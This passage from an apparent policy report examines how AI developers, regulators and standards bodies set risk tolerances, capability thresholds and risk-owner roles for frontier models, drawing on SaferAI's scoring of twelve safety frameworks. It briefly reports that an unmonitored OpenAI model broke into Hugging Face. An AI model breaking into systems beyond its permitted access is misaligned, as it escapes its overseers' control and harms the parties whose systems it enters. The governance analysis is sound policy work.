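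The survey shows how widely experts share this view. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. In all, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements under 13 questions, such as who should set thresholds, how to justify them and what should happen when a company exceeds one. The statements in the table concern thresholds of every type, including capability thresholds.

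| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies should set them together, for instance with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

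Respondents disagreed more strongly with companies being the sole decision-makers than with anything else in the survey. One of the statements they agreed with most strongly was that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44), and they wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a company had exceeded a threshold (1.56).

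Respondents were less clear about what should replace company control. A panel can collect opinions, but somebody must decide when its members disagree, and the survey did not establish who that should be. The sample was also small and leaned towards people already involved in AI policy, and nearly a third of respondents were in the United States. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have encouraged people to assume that they were.

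Of all the groups listed, respondents least wanted input from the public, which averaged 0.66, compared with 1.43 for academic and research institutions and 1.12 for AI companies. Some respondents doubted that the public, including the people most at risk, had enough technical knowledge. That is a reasonable objection to asking the public how likely an attack is, but a much weaker objection to asking how much harm is tolerable. The US nuclear regulator consulted the public when it set its safety goals in 1983.

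The OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held their discussion at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. Representatives of nuclear power and aviation joined people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI, the EU's AI Office and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to the OECD, some participants warned against simple analogies with older industries, because frontier AI is new, keeps changing and has many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it.

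Participants in Paris agreed that setting a threshold involves judging how safe is safe enough, and noted that a precise probability can hide this judgement. Science can at most establish whether a plant meets a limit of "one in a million", even though the number looks like a scientific finding. The participants also warned against groupthink over the usual list of weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, since people with different expertise might prioritise other dangers.

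A regulator has more authority than a company to make such judgements, but usually only within its own country, and a limit that one country chose would affect people in many others. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poor one. They conclude that the decision cannot be left to industry, and cite a 2024 study in which between 51% and 78% of experts wanted third parties to set limits on intolerable risk.

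Some developers now want governments to take a larger role. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for legislation that prepares for abilities "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making".

A public authority could set the tolerance and let developers estimate the risk, as Touzet and colleagues suggest. The authority would still need enough expertise to notice when an estimate was too low.

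### Berkeley's intolerable risks

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to describe what a limit should contain. They consulted experts from companies, government, universities and civil society at a roundtable in November 2024 and a workshop that December. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, toxic content, manipulation and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

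Most of their thresholds are descriptions rather than probabilities. For weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals for planning and carrying out an attack. For economic disruption, a system crosses it if it could displace so many jobs that, without measures such as a basic income, large groups of people could no longer support themselves. Their templates for numerical limits leave the percentages blank.

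They advise setting thresholds well before disaster. For a model whose weights the developer intends to publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw the model later. They also recommend applying some thresholds without counting safeguards, since users can often bypass them. Under SaferAI's calculation, in contrast, a developer can build a more capable model if its safeguards are good enough.

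Raman and colleagues suggest that when an estimate has a range, a developer could require the upper end to be below the limit, and collect more evidence if the range crosses it. They would also set earlier limits where society is harder to defend. Physical defences against biological weapons, for example, take much longer to build than a software patch, which a company can release within days.

They think a small increase in ability should prompt further testing and work on safeguards, rather than count as intolerable. If every measurable increase stopped a release, developers would have a reason to run less sensitive tests.

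Koessler and colleagues would always consider benefits when setting a risk limit, and would allow more risk for a more useful technology. Raman and colleagues would weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk. They consider intolerable risks absolute, so no benefit can excuse a failure to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. This position is attractive for an irreparable disaster, but it is harder to apply to their broader list of risks. A model that displaces many workers might also make medicine much cheaper, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that exchange.

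### Total risk and added risk

A tolerance also needs a baseline. Absolute risk is the total chance of a harm, whatever its cause. Marginal risk is the amount a model adds. If the yearly chance of a major cyberattack is 10% without a new model and 10.5% with it, the absolute risk is 10.5% and the marginal risk is 0.5 percentage points.

For dangers that already exist, a developer may be unable to meet a limit on absolute risk. In this example, criminals alone would push the risk of major cyberattacks above a 5% limit, even if the developer closed down. Koessler and colleagues therefore generally prefer marginal risk for such dangers. For a new danger, such as losing control of an AI system, the baseline is close to zero, so absolute and marginal risk are almost the same.

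They advise expressing the increase in absolute terms, such as extra deaths or percentage points. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

It is harder to decide what the world without the model contains. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes a fixed historical standard from a comparison with the risk that exists when the developer makes its decision. OpenAI has used fixed dates, including 2021 for biology and chemistry. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it also measures AI's contribution to its own research against what its researchers could do in 2024.

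Microsoft's policy uses a moving baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the company considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. SaferAI objects that this makes Microsoft's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. If a careless competitor publishes a dangerous model, a similar model from Microsoft will appear to add less risk than it would have before.

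### How total risk can rise unnoticed

The next table uses invented figures to show the effect of a moving baseline. Before any AI model is available, the yearly chance of a particular disaster is 1%. Five companies then release models in turn, and each promises to add no more than 0.5 percentage points.

| Release | Yearly chance of disaster afterwards | Increase over the models already available | Increase over the world without AI |
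|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Company B | 1.8% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Company C | 2.2% | 0.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Company D | 2.6% | 0.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Company E | 3.0% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |

Every company keeps its promise, yet the risk triples. With the world without AI as the baseline, the limit would have stopped Company B.

The main *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the gradual build-up of risk from successive models to water slowly heating around a frog. It recommends that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk. Raman and colleagues call using existing models as a baseline a "slippery slope", particularly for open-weight releases. Nobody can recall published weights, so each open-weight release raises the baseline permanently.

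Judging models by their marginal risk can also leave no company responsible for an increase in risk. If two companies offer equally dangerous models and criminals need only one, withdrawing either model would not reduce the risk. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although the two models together may have increased risk greatly.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that, under their policies, several companies may weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company might do this after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards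 more protective than the rival's.

These conditions would prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of its least careful competitor, but it could still come close. If a rival blocked 50% of misuse, OpenAI could go from blocking 90% to blocking 55% and still be more protective than the rival. One careless company could lower the standard of every developer with a similar rule. The check on overall risk might not prevent this, because once the rival's model is available, weaker safeguards elsewhere may add little to the overall risk.

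Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also addresses rivals, in an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's risk reports are meant to be candid about absolute risk even when a model adds little to it. Readers could then notice increases in total risk that they might otherwise miss, though a report alone does not limit those increases.

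### The defence of marginal risk

GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Its use has a strong argument behind it, which is that a decision about a model should depend on what the decision will change. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one from the public may protect nobody while depriving researchers and small companies of a useful tool.

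Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed the idea for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask what a model adds to existing threats and how well existing defences would cope. An email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so a model that writes such messages might add little danger. Email filters do not help when someone adapts an image model to make fake intimate pictures of a particular person, which is a new risk. Kapoor and colleagues also want the analysis to consider how defences will improve in response.

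The method does not require a moving baseline. An analyst can compare an open release with the world as it is, or with a more restricted release of the same model. The second comparison is often more useful to a developer, because it shows how much risk publishing the weights would add beyond that of offering the model through an online service.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), from November, makes a similar case. An open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to obtain, and the most intensive tests should go to models that surpass the best closed ones. But the framework acknowledges that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines. A comparison at release also cannot establish how much harm will follow, because others may remove the model's protections or train it further. The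 framework therefore recommends deciding in advance which changes will trigger a new comparison.

Fixed baselines have a weakness too. A model might help users far more than the tools of 2021 did and still add nothing to what anyone can find today. A company that restricted it would burden itself without making the world safer. The same reasoning led Anthropic to stop promising an automatic pause.

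An authority could judge individual releases by their marginal risk and still limit the total. For example, it could decide that all frontier models together may add no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with a world without them. Under that limit, Companies A and B in the table could release their models, but Company C would have to wait until better safeguards or public defences had reduced the total. The authority would also have to decide whether it was fair for the first two companies to use most of the allowance. A single developer could not enforce the limit, because it doesn't know its rivals' risks in detail or control what they release.

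## What developers' policies and official rules have adopted

Frontier developers have widely adopted capability tests, safeguards and procedures for approving a release. But when SaferAI scored the policies of twelve companies, it found that none stated a maximum level of risk with a probability attached. Official rules now require companies to explain their decisions more fully, but mostly let each company choose how much risk is acceptable.

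### How SaferAI scored twelve policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues (SaferAI, December 2025, revised April 2026), scored every company that had published a policy under the Seoul commitments. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

The graders scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A company received 0% if its policy did not mention a practice, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency.

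Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Stelling and colleagues take the 54% as a sign that companies could do much better now. However, companies outside the five leading developers scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. These companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

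The table shows some of the results that bear most directly on tolerance, treatment and responsibility.

| Practice | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a risk tolerance | 7% | 22% (Meta) |
| Halting work if safeguards fall short | 25% | 50% (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI) |
| Securing the model against theft | 28% | 74% (Amazon) |
| Preventing misuse | 25% | 40% (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI) |
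| Preventing loss of control | 6% | 30% (OpenAI) |
| Naming an owner for each key risk | 10% | 75% (Microsoft) |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead | 63% | 75% (six companies) |
| Internal audit of AI risk | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |

### A size of harm without a probability

OpenAI, for example, scored 16% for risk tolerance. The graders gave it 50% for describing a tolerance in words, 10% for attaching numbers to part of it, and 0% for a fully numerical limit. The 10% was partial credit for OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which gives figures for deaths and damage but no maximum probability.

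These three scores average 20% and make up four-fifths of the tolerance score. The remaining fifth depends on whether a company consulted the public or regulators and justified any departure from other industries' limits. OpenAI received nothing for this part:

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%

Meta scored highest, at 22%, because it named the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. All twelve companies scored 0% for setting a fully numerical risk tolerance. Even a company that combined the best practices would have scored only 23%, so companies would gain little by copying one another.

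Some companies had ways to estimate or rank risks but did not say how much risk they would accept. NVIDIA's policy calculated risk as likelihood × severity × observability, and Cohere's rated the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. Both policies scored 3% for risk tolerance.

The scores partly reflect SaferAI's criteria, which come from the framework by Campos and colleagues and its preference for numerical limits. A company that described its tolerance perfectly in words, consulted widely and justified every departure, but gave no numbers, would have scored only about 47%, even though ISO 31000 would allow it to use words alone. Still, nine of the twelve companies scored 25% or less even for a verbal description, so the missing numbers were not the only problem.

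### Safeguards and responsibility

Developers' policies were most detailed about protecting models from theft. Amazon's policy had nearly three pages on security, named specific encryption standards, and described using mathematical methods to verify some protections. Companies can borrow such measures from ordinary cybersecurity, but they have no comparable set of established practices for preventing misuse of AI.

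Most companies listed safeguards against misuse without linking each one to a capability level. None set a measurable target for the safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to defeat them below 1%. If a SaferAI-style calculation had required safeguards to block 80% of misuse, these policies would have contained no figure to compare with that requirement.

For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that its models were safe but gave no plan for producing one. OpenAI listed results its safeguards should achieve, such as a model that cannot carry out tasks on its own, but set no measurable thresholds for deciding whether they were met.

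Developers also qualified their promises to halt. Meta's promise applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were material and unjustifiable, which left xAI to decide whether they were.

Microsoft came closest to naming risk owners in ISO's sense, because it delegated AI risk management to designated senior executives. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, but the graders could not tell whether this person was supposed to make risk decisions or challenge the people who made them. Banks and other high-risk industries often separate these jobs so that the person who wants to launch a product is not the only one who judges its danger.

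Other companies had different parts of such a system. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had a management committee for AI risk that included its head of technology risk and its general counsel. OpenAI had an internal safety group, though the company's leadership could make decisions without it. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

Outside audits can also leave out the main question, which is whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had written every required report without judging the risk itself.

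Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could fix many governance problems by adopting methods that other industries have used for years. Improving risk analysis may be harder because the necessary methods may not exist yet. For example, a company could appoint a risk owner much sooner than it could estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

### Commitments that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their policies during the study, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might give vetted experts fuller versions of its publications. The earlier policy had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain circumstances, whereas the later one said "we may notify" them.

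Google DeepMind made its threshold for automated AI research less precise. The older version gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the newer one referred to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". An outsider with data on progress could argue that a model had crossed the older threshold, but with the newer one would also have to guess what Google DeepMind considered substantial.

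The company also replaced a promise to update its safety cases with a statement that it might do so if necessary, and it stopped naming the internal councils that reviewed its decisions. It allowed itself to consider how much risk a model added compared with competitors' models, which introduces the moving baseline discussed earlier.

A company may have good reasons for such changes, and may keep a practice that its policy no longer mentions. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it is correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment. Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it dropped its promise of an automatic pause in February 2026. The change still weakened its commitment, but readers could assess the argument for it.

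### What the scores leave out

The graders judged companies on their written policies, not their actions. xAI's policy promised to share test results, yet the company released Grok 4 without the usual report on its capabilities and safety. A company could also score well with a threshold that was far too high, since the criteria mostly checked whether a practice was present, not whether it was good enough.

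Other graders have reached different results by including more evidence. SaferAI gave Meta 21%, whereas the website AI Lab Watch gave it 5%; both gave Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI credited Meta for explicit written commitments. Broader assessments also consider evidence such as published safety research and reports on individual models.

The graders were also not fully independent. SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third with 24%, and disclosed this in the study. The overall finding of low scores would hold without G42, but G42's high marks for governance raised the composite.

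Several scores also apply to policies that companies have since replaced. The graders used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, and Meta and Google DeepMind issued new versions of theirs in April 2026. Anthropic would probably score below 50% for halting work now, though its regular risk reports might raise its scores on other criteria. OpenAI still uses the *Preparedness Framework* that was graded, but it has since added a separate governance policy.

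### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from these models' advanced abilities. Following a voluntary code is one way to show compliance. The code's section on severe risks is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

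Signatories follow much the same sequence as ISO 31000. They identify risks, analyse them and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and start again. But the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so harm to people outside the company counts.

For each systemic risk, the company normally sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current level. In the earlier example of a simulated cyberattack with 30 steps, a company might set tiers at 10, 20 and 25 steps. If its model could complete 18 steps, the next tier would be 20. The company would describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when one of its models would reach the next tier.

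The company must also justify its tiers by explaining how they keep individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. This requires more than SaferAI found in the twelve policies, none of which scored above 50% for showing that thresholds and safeguards together kept risk below a tolerance.

However, the code does not require a numerical limit. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but may use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". They must also set and justify acceptance criteria in advance, but each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

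Companies must include a safety margin when they apply their criteria. The margin should allow for later improvements in a model's abilities, tests that underestimate them, and safeguards that people defeat. For example, if better software tools might let the model complete three more steps of the simulated attack, a company could treat a result of 22 steps as 25.

The code does not specify the size of the margin, but suggests considering how accurate similar past assessments have been. A company whose earlier assessments had been too optimistic would therefore have a reason to leave a larger margin.

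A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. This requirement is stricter than ISO 31000, and it applies even to signatories whose own policies no longer promise an automatic halt.

### Who answers for risk under the code

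The code is more specific about responsibility than about tolerance. It divides the work into four roles and describes an arrangement that the European Commission will presume adequate.

| Role | Who would hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Owning the risks | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research |
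| Supporting and monitoring the process | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Checking that the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar person, with help from outside reviewers where appropriate |

This arrangement would resolve the uncertainty over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer by having one person make decisions and another challenge them. If the head of research wanted to train a more capable model, for instance, that person would own the risk, while the chief risk officer would monitor how the company assessed it. Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements.

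The code also addresses some of the transparency problems that SaferAI found. Signatories must record how and why they change their policies. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, receives the full policy within five business days of its confirmation. The public may see only a summary, so a company could have to give the regulator a detailed explanation that the public cannot read.

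All twelve companies in SaferAI's study scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Under the code, signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. A company could still release a model before those findings are public.

One exemption brings back the problem of a moving baseline. A signatory does not have to meet the code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable if a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weaker model. But it also means that when one company publishes a powerful model's weights, another company may no longer have to meet the commitment for its own model.

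### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could use these powers to challenge a company that had ignored its own tiers or failed to justify them. It would be harder to challenge one that had followed every step but set lenient tiers, because there is no official figure to compare the tiers with. The two sides would have to argue about whether the criteria were "appropriate".

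Enforcement also depends on whether the regulator has enough experts. When the code came out, the people who led the drafting of this chapter called for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They had assumed the rules on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few years.

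The drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold and consider measures other than computing power. Otherwise, the AI Office might have to spend its time on many models no longer at the frontier. They also recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from models that a developer uses only internally.

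The law counts an incident as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law, like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, sets no maximum probability. It therefore requires a stated process rather than a stated level of acceptable risk.

Developers must explain how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, and use the results when deciding whether to release a model. They choose the thresholds themselves. They must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and agreed industry best practices.

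A developer could cite ISO 31000 to help meet this last requirement. That might improve its process, but it would not supply a ceiling.

The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company that promised to block 95% of misuse attempts and blocked only 90% would have broken a clear commitment, but the state would find a violation harder to prove if the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. The penalty could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer policies.

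SB 53 partly counters this by requiring companies to publish important changes, with a justification, within 30 days, though they can still lower their standards. The $1 million fine is small, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer the duty covers.

A company can also publish more than one policy. Anthropic released a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 to meet the California law. SaferAI continued to grade the *Responsible Scaling Policy* because it was more comprehensive. Outsiders may therefore have to look beyond a company's best-known policy to learn which promises the state can enforce.

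### Warning lines in a Chinese framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It draws on ISO 31000 and covers governance and how to identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks. It also calls for developers to set thresholds, termed yellow lines and red lines, in advance.

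A yellow line is an early warning. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. A red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development or deployment. Below both lines, the developer may release the model as usual but should keep monitoring it.

Assessors place a model by considering its abilities, the setting in which people will use it, and the possible source of the threat. This partly connects capability with actual risk, which many company policies do not do.

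The framework, which developers do not have to adopt, combines the ISO process with a firmer rule about when to stop. Its red lines resemble Meta's named outcomes because they describe intolerable situations rather than setting one maximum probability of harm.

China's official guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. A national standards committee issued its second version in September 2025. The framework sorts risks into grades and recommends ways to manage them, but does not require developers to state a numerical maximum for catastrophic risk.

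For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) also recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, testing for dangerous capabilities before release, and giving people a way to take over or shut the system down. Its contributors come from Chinese companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, and from foreign organisations such as SaferAI.

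The World Internet Conference presents these as its writers' views, not the position of any country. It assessed 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in institutions and organisation than in technical testing, verification and accountability. A government can create an agency fairly quickly, but the agency then needs people and methods to check developers' claims.

### Britain's plan for best practice

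The UK has no law specifically for frontier AI safety. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 12 October, instead proposes that the institute work with developers on technical practices and controls. This follows the prime minister's September commitment to develop principles and standards for the security and transparency of the most capable systems.

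The institute wants to address risks that arise during development as well as after release, but it says it is not trying to impose requirements. Its plan therefore does not require a stated level of risk or a particular process, though the resulting practices could later inform formal standards.

Members of Parliament want the government to go further. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the country's approach. The first is that acceptable harms and risk thresholds have not been defined. Others include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and the lack of a legal power to stop a release.

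The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. This is close to SaferAI's long-term aim of having public authorities set risk tolerance. The AI Security Institute could supply evidence for that decision, but it is not a regulator. It relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release or action when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

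The committee also recommends that developers have a legal duty to prevent harm. ISO 31000 focuses on an organisation's own objectives, and the duty would change the incentives this creates, because harm to other people could put the company in breach of the law. Under a general duty, courts or regulators would still have to decide how much risk was too much, unless the government defined it.

### Standards in preparation

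Formal standards could eventually replace some of these separate arrangements. Under the AI Act, developers may rely on the code to show that they comply until a harmonised European standard is available. Under the code, signatories may also be able to use international standards that cover the same ground. The code's drafters hoped it would become a starting point for global standards.

The European risk management standard now in draft will not fill this role by itself, because the Commission left the duties on general-purpose models out of its request for the standard. The published scope of the ISO 31000 revision also does not mention a ceiling on risks to the public.

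Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. A certificate can show that a company has a system for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and reviewing its decisions, but not that the chance of a catastrophe from a particular model is below a given level. For a new standard to do that, its drafters would have to agree on a limit, or require a public authority to supply one, and specify what evidence a developer needs to show it has met the limit.

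## Whether risk owners and tolerances change decisions

The ISO approach is useful only if it changes what managers do when a deadline is close and a rival is ahead. A company can name risk owners and set a risk tolerance in its policy and still release whatever it likes. Banks and aircraft makers have used similar structures for decades, with mixed results. Several decisions OpenAI and Anthropic made in the second half of 2026 are a first test for AI.

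### Four jobs and the reasons to separate them

Campos and colleagues divide responsibility for risk among much the same four roles as the EU's code does. A risk owner makes the decision, a chief risk officer challenges it but owns no risk, a board committee oversees senior management, and internal auditors check the process and report to that committee.

Suppose the head of research owns the risk of cyber misuse and wants to release a model in October despite borderline test results. The chief risk officer thinks the company should test for another month. A committee of senior managers decides under rules it wrote beforehand, and the board committee hears both arguments. Six months later, the auditors check whether the company ran the tests it based the decision on.

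If the head of research were also the chief risk officer, the only person with a duty to ask for the extra month would be the one who wanted the October launch. A chief risk officer who approved launches would have to report mistakes in her own approvals, and an auditor who designed the tests would be checking his own work. If the chief executive ran the board committee, management would be overseeing itself.

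The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, advised in 2015 that the chief risk officer should not also be the chief financial officer, chief operating officer or head of audit, an arrangement bank supervisors call "dual-hatting". It also advised that the board should approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer and that the bank should disclose it publicly.

The benefit of separating reviewers depends on how independent their mistakes are. In a hypothetical case where three reviewers each miss a fifth of serious flaws, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of the flaws (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But AI reviewers may all rely on the same test of the model. If that test fails to reveal a tenth of the flaws, the share that all three miss rises to about 11%, and adding reviewers cannot bring it below 10%.

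*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A risk owner and a chief risk officer who shared that estimate would probably have made the same mistake. An auditor could have helped by asking the simpler question of whether any models were running without monitoring.

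### The posts that companies have now

The table matches the four jobs with the closest posts and bodies that the companies have described publicly.

| Job | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal bodies, which the 2025 policy stopped naming | Designated senior executives |
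| Challenge | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | The same internal bodies, as far as outsiders can tell | A related role, described only briefly |
| Oversee | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Board of Alphabet, the parent company | Board |
| Audit | Outside reviewers, including METR | Outside assessors, in a pilot | Alphabet's general internal audit | Internal audit |

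OpenAI has described its arrangement in the most detail. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board can reverse that decision.

The advisers have limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms and must approve any renewal. An adviser who expects to oppose several launches in a row may therefore doubt that they will be reappointed.

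OpenAI's chief executive in effect owns every severe risk at the company. This makes it clear whom to blame, but the same person also answers for revenue, fundraising and competition. Campos and colleagues prefer a model in which designated senior managers each own particular risks and a committee of senior managers concentrates on decisions about risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names more posts, including a head of preparedness, a head of safety systems and a chief compliance officer. The people in these posts can propose changes to the framework, but it doesn't assign each of them a risk. The directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee systemic risk for the purposes of EU law.

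It is also unclear how many staff support these posts. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A rule like the Basel Committee's would at least require the company to disclose publicly when it removed the head of such a team.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest to a chief risk officer, and SaferAI scored Anthropic far above other companies for this role. The officer and the chief executive both approve the risk reports. This is useful if it gives the officer a veto, but it also makes the officer partly responsible for the decision, so someone else has to be willing to criticise it.

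### Schuett's case for three lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, one of the GovAI researchers who proposed using risk tolerance to set capability thresholds, has also argued for separating these jobs. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies a model that many banks and other large companies use. The first line is the managers who build and sell the product and deal with its risks every day. The second is specialists who advise and challenge them, and the third is internal audit. The board relies on all three for information.

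Schuett expects the model to help companies find risks that nobody is managing. For example, a research team might assume the security team monitors AI models during training, while the security team assumes its job starts when an AI model is finished. Listing who covers each risk would expose the gap. He also thinks the model would make existing safety work more effective and help boards oversee management.

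Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues separately for the third line, internal audit. Models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, companies find it hard to prevent harm once a model is in use, and nobody can assess the risks with confidence. In these conditions, a board that hears only from management may get too favourable a picture. Internal auditors could tell the board which practices do not work, and employees could raise concerns with them confidentially.

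Senior management may itself get too favourable a picture, even if nobody lies. Campos and colleagues point out that managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news, which can filter out the bad. If warnings go through four managers and each passes on 70% of those they receive, only about 24% reach the top. Internal audit can bypass those managers because it can investigate any part of the company and report directly to the board.

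Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. The last limit is serious for AI because an accountant can learn to check whether managers signed the right forms, but may not notice that a test failed to draw out a model's full ability.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how much technical information auditors need, how often they should carry out audits and whether they should be employees. Employees are less likely to leak secrets, but outsiders find it easier to criticise the company. A company could use both by having a small permanent team hire outside specialists for particular audits.

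### Banks and aircraft makers

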